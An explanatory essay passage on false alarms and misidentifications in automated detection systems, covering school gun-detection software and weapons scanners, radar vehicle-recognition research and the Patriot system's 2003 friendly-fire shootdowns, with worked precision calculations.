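Engineers train a gun detector like any other object detector, but with very few known classes. It raises an alert only when its score for "gun" exceeds a threshold. Unlike the bus, tank and truck network, it can therefore assign an image to none of its known classes, and it does so almost all the time.

The makers also train such software on harmless objects that people hold. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that Omnilert has claimed its detector distinguishes guns from mobile phones, hand tools and common office objects. Harmless objects that the makers did not think of are unknown classes. If Omnilert's training pictures contained no crumpled crisp packets, the score for one would depend on the features it shares with a pistol, such as an angular shape sticking out of a fist.

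Distance makes the task harder. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, a pistol 20 centimetres long spans about 38 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 10 at 20 metres. Ten pixels show very little of a pistol, so the hand and arm around it may be more informative. In a press release, Omnilert describes software that recognises both a gun and "physical behavior consistent with gun violence". If it works that way, the inspector general's finding about Allen's hand and the company's remarks about the bag may both be right.

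Posture also played a part in a false alarm at a Florida middle school in December 2025. News outlets reported that ZeroEyes, a competing system, had flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and that the school had gone into lockdown. ZeroEyes also uses human reviewers, and they had approved the alert. The company defended it, saying the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

Engineers can add crisp packets and clarinets to the training pictures, but this would probably not help with an object that resembles neither.

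### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms if guns are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a school district's cameras make 10 million observations, each of one person passing one camera, and that 10 of these show a gun. The detector finds 95% of guns and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 observations without a gun. It will produce about 9.5 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms will be real.

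In general, precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of observations that show a gun, $r$ is the share of guns that the detector finds, and $f$ is the share of harmless observations that set it off. Raising $r$ to 100% hardly matters here, since 10 true alarms out of 110 is still about 9%. To make half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to reduce $f$ from one in 100,000 to about one in a million.

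Now suppose a new snack becomes popular, and 10,000 of the 10 million observations show someone holding the packet. If the detector mistakes the packet for a gun one time in a hundred, it raises another 100 false alarms, and the share of real alarms falls from 9% to under 5%. If it does so one time in ten, it raises another 1,000, and fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The maker could not have learned this from a test run before the snack went on sale.

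The real figures from Baltimore County are no better than those in the illustration. The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The students who filed the lawsuit take this to mean that more than 99% were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That goes slightly further than the finding, because an alert over a toy gun or a school police officer's pistol would not require a call to the police either, and the software would have identified the pistol correctly. But such cases seem unlikely to make up most of the alerts.

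One of the students' lawyers says the county has 12 false alarms a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If each camera analysed just one picture a second around the clock, the software would raise a false alarm about once in 68 million pictures. A vendor could truthfully advertise extraordinary accuracy even if a school official were right to complain that nearly all the alarms are false.

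The alleged 90% confidence rating is misleading for the same reason. Suppose Omnilert had tested its software on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, and 90 of every 100 alerts with this rating were correct. In a school with a thousand times as many harmless objects as guns, the same 90 correct alerts would come with 10,000 false ones instead of 10. Fewer than 1% of the alerts would then be correct, and a principal would have no way of knowing this from the "90%" next to a student's picture.

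### What human reviewers add

Omnilert says it wants its software to flag anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This policy is sensible as long as an alert only asks someone to look at a picture, which takes seconds and can remove most of the false alarms. In the illustration, a reviewer who dismissed 95% of the false alarms and passed 99% of the true alerts would leave about 5 false alarms and 9.4 true alerts, raising precision from 9% to about 65%. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise it to 97% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

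They probably would not. A picture that fools the software is more likely than most to fool a person too, and if it fools the first reviewer it may well fool the second. Omnilert's spokesman said that the Kenwood image looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen disagreed when the police showed it to him, saying "It looked like a bag of chips." The safety officials evidently agreed with Allen, since they cancelled the alert within two minutes.

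The superintendent at the time, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). That fairly describes the software, but the procedure for handling its alerts was weaker. According to the complaint, the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. People with the power to summon armed officers therefore received the alert before the district's own reviewers had reached a decision.

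The district could instead have sent the alert only to its reviewers and told everyone else once the reviewers had confirmed it. In a real shooting, that might delay the warning by a minute or two, during which people could die. The delay may still be worth accepting, because alerts are so rarely real and an armed response to a false one can be so dangerous. This is especially true if the reviewers can warn everyone immediately when a picture plainly shows a gunman.

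The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators had heard that principals received training in person before the system went live but found no attendance records to confirm it. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators in November 2025.

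### A gun the cameras missed

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a girl in the cafeteria, injured a boy and then killed himself. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reports that the school had Omnilert's software on its cameras, but the software did not detect the gun.

A spokesman for the Nashville schools said that the gunman's position had not given the cameras a close enough view for the software to raise an alarm. His explanation, quoted in *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*, fits the pixel arithmetic above. The software was built to detect guns, but a gun that is too small in the image, or covered by a hand or jacket, gives a detector little to recognise. A lower threshold might catch a few more such guns, but with many more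 false alarms, and it cannot help when the gun isn't visible.

Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that in 2026 a survivor of the shooting, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. The suit alleges that Omnilert oversold its product, for instance by claiming that visual gun detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, a lawyer argues that even if the software worked as designed, Omnilert could be liable for not telling schools about known limits that depend on lighting, camera placement and distance from the weapon. This argument may matter more for other vendors than the claim of overselling.

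### Evolv's scanners

Evolv, another US company, sells walk-through scanners instead of camera software. People pass between two pillars that measure how the metal they carry disturbs a magnetic field, and software compares the measurements with patterns typical of weapons. Like camera software, it has to separate weapons from whatever else people carry, and some harmless objects give similar readings.

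The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had made deceptive claims about its scanners' ability to find weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the scanners had failed several times to detect weapons in schools but had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student.

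The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect and required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. It said the case was about past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology.

Outsiders have published few tests of these products. BBC News reported in 2022 that a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi had tested Evolv's scanner with large knives, and that it missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The sample is small, but a scanner that detected nearly all knives would be very unlikely to miss so many by chance. When the New York police tried the scanners at subway stations in 2024, they counted 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, so about 9% of the alarms were for a weapon. It is unknown how many weapons the scanners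 missed, because the police did not search everyone who passed without an alarm.

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, officials told a city committee in January 2026 that about 14,000 people enter through the scanners each morning and that roughly 30% set off an alert, nearly always because of items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. At that rate, a 180-day school year would bring about 750,000 alerts. The scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

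School officials argued that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. Low precision doesn't rule this out, because a perfect deterrent would leave only false alarms. But the figures could also be the same if few students had brought weapons before the scanners were installed, or if the scanners were missing weapons. To tell these explanations apart, the district would need to compare its schools with similar schools that have no scanners, or test the scanners with concealed weapons.

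Baltimore City's false alarms are far more common than Omnilert's but much less dangerous, because someone at the door can normally check the object by searching the bag. The officers at Kenwood could find out what the object was only by approaching a teenager they believed to be armed.

### Lawsuits and contracts in 2026

In *Allen v. Omnilert*, filed on 17 November 2026, the four Kenwood students accuse the company of negligence and the police of an unlawful search. They seek damages and a court order to stop the county's schools from using Omnilert or anything comparable until the schools have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

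All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with one group than another, for example if dark skin gives less contrast with a dark object in poor light. Investigators could check by comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The finding also does not cover the people who acted on the alert, and Allen's grandfather doubts that the principal would have reported white students.

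Schools are still buying and trying these systems. In August 2026 the leaders of Montgomery County's schools, also in Maryland, faced questions about a pilot of AI weapons screening after the superintendent quietly signed a contract for it (Ramirez, *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*, 2026). Baltimore County told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The county's three-year, $2.6 million contract ends in 2027.

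## Recognising military vehicles in radar images

Radar images are harder for people to check than the photographs in a gun detector's alerts. A school official can often tell a bag of crisps from a pistol in a photograph, but a tank may appear in a radar image only as a cluster of bright points next to a dark patch. Armed forces use radar anyway because it works at night and through cloud, and researchers have spent decades working on software that recognises vehicles in the images.

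The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes into a much sharper picture than the antenna could produce from one position. Each pixel records the strength and timing of an echo. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that software can discard the timing and keep a greyscale picture of the strength. Metal corners send a strong echo back to the radar, while a flat plate may reflect the pulse elsewhere. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees can therefore change which parts of it look bright.

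### From a radar scene to a name

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard procedure to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. The software first searches the whole scene for spots that stand out from their surroundings. It then examines these more closely and discards those that look like natural clutter, such as trees. Finally, it cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each remaining spot and assigns the chip to a class.

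The search usually compares each pixel with the average brightness $\mu$ of the ground around it. In the simplest model of the grainy noise in radar images, the chance that a pixel of bare ground exceeds a threshold $T$ is

$$P_{\text{false}} = e^{-T/\mu}$$

With a threshold of 14 times the average, about one background pixel in 1.2 million would be falsely flagged, so a scene of 100 million pixels would contain about 80 false spots. The calculation uses no list of vehicles, so an unfamiliar missile launcher stands out as well as a familiar tank if it reflects as strongly. The closer examination is less neutral, because engineers choose its tests of size and shape with particular vehicles in mind, and it might discard an unusually large launcher as clutter.

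Older systems identified a vehicle by comparing its chip with stored reference images of each type, taken from many directions, and choosing the closest match. A neural network learns from such images instead. In both cases, the reference images are the system's library. A vehicle type with no images in the library is an unknown class, while a type with images from only some angles is a known class that may appear in a new condition.

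### Scores near 99%

The standard test is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. Researchers normally use ten of its vehicle types: a bulldozer, a Soviet military truck and eight armed vehicles of Soviet design, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. The usual training set has 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17°, meaning the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal. The test set has 3,203 images taken at 15°. Neural networks now identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

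The test is easier than that figure suggests. Every vehicle in it belongs to a known class, and the viewing angle is only two degrees from the one used in training. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), only two of the ten classes include several variants of the vehicle, with slightly different equipment. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a network would handle another T-62 with different fittings, even though that vehicle would still belong to a known class.

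*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger and more varied dataset of the same name. It covers 40 civilian vehicle models, from cars to trucks, in five kinds of scene and at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Some vehicles are off-centre or partly hidden. The dataset has no tanks, so it tests recognition methods, not the ability to find military targets.

### Recognition with the vehicle removed

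Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, asked whether high scores on these two sets come from the vehicles at all. He took ConvNeXt-Small, a network already trained on photographs, and trained separate copies on differently masked versions of the images. One version had a black square over the vehicle. Another showed only the contents of that square. A third showed the position of the square and nothing else, in case the vehicle's placement gave away its type. The results are averages of three training runs:

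| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Position of the square only | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground visible, yet the network still identified the hidden vehicle nearly three times in four. Schumacher and colleagues had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that the same ground clutter appears in the training and test images and that several recognition methods used it. This may be because each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground while the radar flew past, but details of how the images were collected are not public.

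These figures show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. They don't show that a network trained on whole images uses it, because Shaya trained a new network for each kind of input. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya describes, tests this more directly. They trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then removed the ground from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, close to the 27% it fell to when they hid the vehicle instead. The unfamiliar blank surroundings may account for some of the fall, but a network that relied mainly on the vehicle should have been much more accurate.

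The ATRNet-STAR result may have a simpler cause. Its standard test assigns images to training and testing at random, so a test image can be almost identical to a training image of the same vehicle from a neighbouring direction, with nearly the same ground around it. Shadows may also provide a clue. At 15°, a truck 3 metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long, part of which could extend beyond the black square. In an earlier study on MSTAR, a network given only the shadows was right 77% of the time.

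### New scenes

In a harder ATRNet-STAR test, the network trains on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then has to recognise the same vehicle models near factories, in urban areas and in woodland. Shaya measured 96.8% accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8% when the network trained and tested only on the square around the vehicle, so the background had evidently contributed to its errors. A network given only the background scored 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones.

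Hiding the background recovered 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so most of the fall must have other causes. One possible cause is the size of the square, which is 80 by 80 pixels. The median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of a typical "vehicle only" image is still ground. Nearby walls and trees can also hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes. The network also had little chance to learn what stays the same when the scene changes, because 29 of the 40 models appeared in only one training scene.

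Shaya tested whether a network trained on radar images would do better than one trained on photographs. The radar network was SARATR-X, which other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. On whole images, it did about as well as ConvNeXt in the standard tests. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, so it was better than ConvNeXt at using the background. Learning to fill in missing terrain may have taught it a lot about terrain, but Shaya did not test this explanation.

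In the new scenes SARATR-X reached only 16.8%. ATRNet-STAR had reported a slightly better result for it than for ConvNeXt on this test, 19.5% against 16.5%, so the ranking depends on how the networks are trained. Both results are far too low for practical use.

### Unfamiliar angles

A radar operator cannot always choose the angle from which to view a vehicle. To find out how much the angle matters, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them at the others. Each network received the same number of images per vehicle model, however many angles they covered. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle:

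| Gap | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57% | 37–73% |
| 30° | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45° | 26% | 22–30% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% when tested at that same angle. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. With a 15° gap between training and test angles, average accuracy was 57.9% for one training angle, 57.5% for two and 56.3% for three. A network trained only at 30° was right 71.0% of the time at 45°, but one trained at both 15° and 30° was right only 63.9% of the time, because it had half as many images from 30°, the more useful angle. Adding new images at more angles might help, but Shaya did not test that.

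The steepest view, 60°, was the hardest to reach from other angles. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting parts all change fastest there. Layover occurs because radar places echoes by distance. The top of a vehicle is closer to an aircraft overhead than its base is, so the top appears shifted towards the radar. For a vehicle of height $h$ seen at depression angle $d$, the lengths on flat ground are

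$$\text{shadow} = \frac{h}{\tan d} \qquad \text{layover} = h \tan d$$

For a vehicle 3 metres high, the shadow shrinks from 11.2 to 5.2 metres as the angle increases from 15° to 30°, but only from 3.0 to 1.7 metres between 45° and 60°. Layover grows by 0.9 metres over the first interval and 2.2 metres over the second, which makes it a more plausible explanation than the change in shadow length for the difficulty at 60°.

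The US Air Force had already found that a change of view could make a target-recognition program less accurate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 on a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer. The experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate was 90%.

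Simpson blamed the training data. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so his account does not show how much each contributed. He also did not say whether the sensors were radars or how many missiles the test included. Still, the large gap between confidence and accuracy is what one would expect from a network whose confidence had been checked only against familiar views.

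Carmakers can reduce such errors by collecting more pictures of pedestrians from more angles. Armed forces cannot easily do the same with an opponent's missiles, as Defense One pointed out. They may have many images from above but hardly any from other angles.

### A library with gaps

A military library is likely to cover some vehicles better than others. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images of 40 vehicle models at two angles, but leaving out ten of the models at the second angle. He then tested the networks at the second angle, and repeated the experiment until each model had been left out once.

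| First angle → test angle | All 40 models missing at the test angle | Ten missing: accuracy on those ten | Ten missing: accuracy on the other thirty | Images of the ten that got the name of one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

In the last row, a network trained without any images at 60° recognised 22.4% of the vehicles at that angle. When the training set included 60° images of thirty vehicle models, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, although the network had as many training images of those ten as before. It labelled 89.5% of their test images as one of the thirty, compared with 75% for random guessing.

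According to Shaya, the network uses the angle itself as a clue. Every 60° image in training showed one of the thirty models, so the network seems to learn that any image that looks like a steep view must show one of them. That rule holds throughout training but is wrong for every test image of the ten missing models.

An operator would probably see the partly filled library as an improvement. If each model appears equally often, accuracy over all 40 models rises from 22.4% to about 54%, and this average hides the loss on the ten. The operator would notice the loss only by testing those ten models separately at the new angle, which requires the images the library lacks.

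Shaya concludes that a gap in the library leads to a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. His results support the misidentification well, but he does not report how confident the networks were. Each network also had to choose one of the 40 models and could not label a vehicle "unknown". The experiment shows how a closed-set network classifies vehicles it was trained on only from another angle, but not whether a rejection threshold would have caught the errors.

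The study is also a preprint by a single author. Most of its results come from one type of network with one training recipe, and the partial-library experiment covers three pairs of angles. The effect did appear in every training run. Shaya has published his code, so other researchers can check whether it holds more widely.

As a simple precaution, he proposes that software calculate the gap between each image's angle, which the radar operator knows, and the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle model. If the gap is large, the software would pass the image to an analyst. This does not require a better network, but it works only for vehicles that are in the library at some angle, because software cannot calculate a gap for a type with no library images.

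Engineers can also fill gaps with simulated radar images, which they calculate from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks for the US Navy and Air Force on simulated images of ten vehicles and tested them on real ones. Average accuracy ranged from 11% to 26% across training runs. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the simulated images, it rose to between 73% and 92%, perhaps because the noise stopped the networks from relying on fine detail that real images lack. They chose the amount of noise by checking the results on real images of the same vehicles. For a vehicle with no real radar images, engineers would have to choose the amount using other vehicles, without knowing whether it would suit the new one.

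### Rejecting vehicles absent from the library

Until recently, designers of target-recognition software paid little attention to unknown vehicles. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022) reported that existing methods assumed a closed set of classes and were not robust to classes absent from training. Researchers have since tried many of the scores developed for photographs, usually by removing some vehicles from a standard dataset and treating them as unknown.

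*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained networks on seven of the MSTAR vehicles and kept three, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, as unknowns. OpenMax, the early method that adds an output for "unknown", classified 73.7% of the mixed test images correctly, compared with 99% in the closed test. The known classes included the BTR-60 and T-62, which are close relatives of the BTR-70 and T-72. Unknowns this similar to known classes are also hard to recognise in photographs.

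*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses heat images of similar vehicles instead of radar images. Its method keeps the existing classifier unchanged and adds a second network, trained on the same known vehicles. The method multiplies the classifier's confidence by a measure of how typical the second network's output is for the chosen class, and rejects the vehicle if the product is too low. Neither network needs examples of unknown vehicles.

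With seven known vehicle types and four unknown ones, the combined score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%. This fell to 79% when Cuellar and colleagues made the tracked vehicles known and the wheeled ones unknown, and was 87% when they swapped the groups. Three competing methods scored between 53% and 67% on the first of these harder tests and between 45% and 80% on the second. One of them, the improved classifier of Vaze and colleagues, scored 53% and 80%, so its performance depended heavily on which vehicles were unknown.

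The study gives another reason to doubt that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unknown objects. In the first test, a larger network raised accuracy on the known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8%, but the AUROC fell from 90% to 82%.

If the scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known vehicles also accepts about 43% of the unknown ones when the AUROC is 90%, and about 69% when it is 79%.

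Results vary similarly for radar images of ships. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) removed one class of ship at a time from the training data. Uncertainty based on softmax reached an AUROC of 75% for fishing vessels in one collection but only 42.5% for tankers in another, which is worse than guessing. A second method ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. Its AUROC was mostly between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The two best methods peaked at 80% to 90%. Each of these figures comes from the network that did best with that method, so a network chosen in advance could do worse.

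Rejection methods can also wrongly flag a familiar vehicle when only the conditions are new. Rainey and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour score to their networks, with a threshold that should flag about 1% of images like those in training. It flagged every image of household objects and every image of pure noise. Depending on the network, it also flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated vehicle images without added noise, even though the networks identified at least 91% of those vehicles correctly.

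Of 1,345 real images from similar angles, 432 were flagged for their most accurate network, which had named about 336 of those correctly. Rejecting every flagged image would have prevented 96 errors but also discarded 336 correct identifications. The flag was still somewhat informative, since the network was right on 78% of flagged images and 92% of the rest. At a depression angle of 30°, the same network had the most images flagged of the four that the researchers studied closely, at 96%, but was also the most accurate, at 81%. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a score cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

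### Counting wrong selections

Suppose a system looks for one type of enemy vehicle in an area with 100 vehicles. Ten are targets, 80 are civilian vehicles of types in the library, and the other ten are non-targets of types absent from the library. The system labels as targets 95% of the actual targets, 2% of the known civilian vehicles and 40% of the vehicles of absent types. These numbers are invented, though 40% is close to what the calculation above gives for an AUROC of 90%.

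| | Vehicles | Share accepted as targets | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Known civilian types | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Types absent from the library | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 15.1 |

On average the system selects 15.1 vehicles, of which 5.6 are not targets, so 37% of its selections are wrong. In a test using only vehicles from the library, it would have made 1.6 wrong selections out of 11.1, giving a predicted error rate of 14%. The system would have performed the same on those vehicles as it does in the field, so the prediction would have been too low only because the test left out vehicles that are not in the library.

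Better recognition of known vehicles cannot eliminate wrong selections. If the system never mistook a known civilian vehicle for a target, 4 of its 13.5 selections, or 30%, would still be wrong. Halving the share of absent types it accepts, from 40% to 20%, would reduce the share of wrong selections slightly more, to 27%.

As with the gun detectors, the error rate also depends on the mix of objects the system is used on. In an area with ten targets, 60 known civilian vehicles and 30 vehicles of types absent from the training data, 58% of its selections would be wrong. An opponent can raise the rate further with decoys.

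Some absent types may be hostile, such as a new missile launcher. If the system accepted the launcher as an older one, it would misidentify a real threat. Rejecting it would leave it off the list of targets. A developer could avoid choosing between these errors by sending every rejected vehicle to an analyst, as Shaya suggests for large gaps in angle. In the first area, the analyst would receive the six vehicles of absent types that the system rejected, but not the four that it accepted. The analyst would also receive any known vehicles that the system rejected.

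## An air-defence battery that misread friendly aircraft

The crew of an air-defence battery may have a minute to decide whether an approaching object is a missile, whereas an analyst with a radar image of an unidentified vehicle can often take longer. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system twice fired at friendly aircraft, destroying a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three airmen.

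A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer combines the measurements into a track, which gives the object's speed, height and path. The computer then classifies the track by criteria that engineers programmed into it, not with a network trained on labelled examples.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

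At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for them. The system sent the radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

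Those criteria covered the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. They were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met the criteria as it started its descent.

The Ministry did not publish the values, but an invented example shows how such a rule can let in an aircraft. Suppose one type of missile flies at 250 to 400 metres per second and another at 700 to 900. A simple rule that covers both might be:

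$$250 \le v \le 900, \qquad \theta \ge 3^\circ, \qquad m \le 2\ \text{km}, \qquad \text{no reply}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle of descent, and $m$ the distance by which the object would miss the radar if it flew straight on. A jet descending towards the battery at 280 metres per second passes the first three tests, and also passes the fourth if its transponder is broken. The rule also accepts speeds between 400 and 700 metres per second, at which neither missile flies. Image classifiers have the same "open space", except that an engineer drew this boundary by hand.

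The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If Iraq had only the faster missile in the example, the rule could start at 700 and the jet would be safe. But the battery would then ignore a slower missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

Rules written by hand can therefore assume a closed set, just as a trained classifier does. The people who write them think of the objects that could produce a certain profile, and the system treats anything that fits the profile as one of those objects. The Tornado was not a new kind of object to an air-defence system. The rule failed because it did not allow for a friendly jet that did not answer. Its one advantage over a neural network was that investigators could read it and identify the fault.

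### The missing reply

This exchange of signals is called identification friend or foe (IFF). It has several modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, but its Mode 1 codes had not been loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

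The Tornado's IFF was faulty. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, especially when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign. If transponders had failed to answer on only 1% of these flights, about 410 friendly flights would have been silent. The Board found that Mode 4 had performed very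 poorly. Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Patriot did well against the missiles it was there to stop. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

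Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed. In a report covered by *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), she pointed out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, and that Patriot could not handle low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that they were still fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted at high altitude.

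The F/A-18 was lost in April, after commanders had added a safeguard. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing.

The system then reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guides its final approach, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. The strike killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. If Hawley's reconstruction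 is right, the computer detected an object that did not exist, and the seeker then failed to reject an aircraft as the wrong kind of target.

In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, whose crew thought the battery was an enemy one and bombed a radar in response.

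Measured as a detector, Patriot found all nine threatening ballistic missiles, a recall of 100%. Nine of its eleven engagements were against real threats, a precision of 82%. Its two errors amount to about one per 20,000 coalition flights, a rate that looks tiny on paper. But the Defense Science Board noted that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system makes an error with probability $f$ at each of $n$ independent observations, the chance of at least one error is

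$$1-(1-f)^n \approx 1-e^{-nf}$$

With two million observations and an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error is 86%. A test with a few thousand friendly flights would probably have shown no errors.

### Choosing a default

A driverless car that is unsure can usually stop, but an air-defence battery under attack has no equally safe response, because a missed threat can kill people. Whatever the reason, an Iranian drone got through Kuwait's air defences in March 2026 and killed six US troops, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026).

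Chow's rule can be adapted to this choice. Let $p$ be the probability that a track is a real missile, $H$ the harm it would do if the battery held fire, and $F$ the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If a shot always destroys its target, firing causes less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

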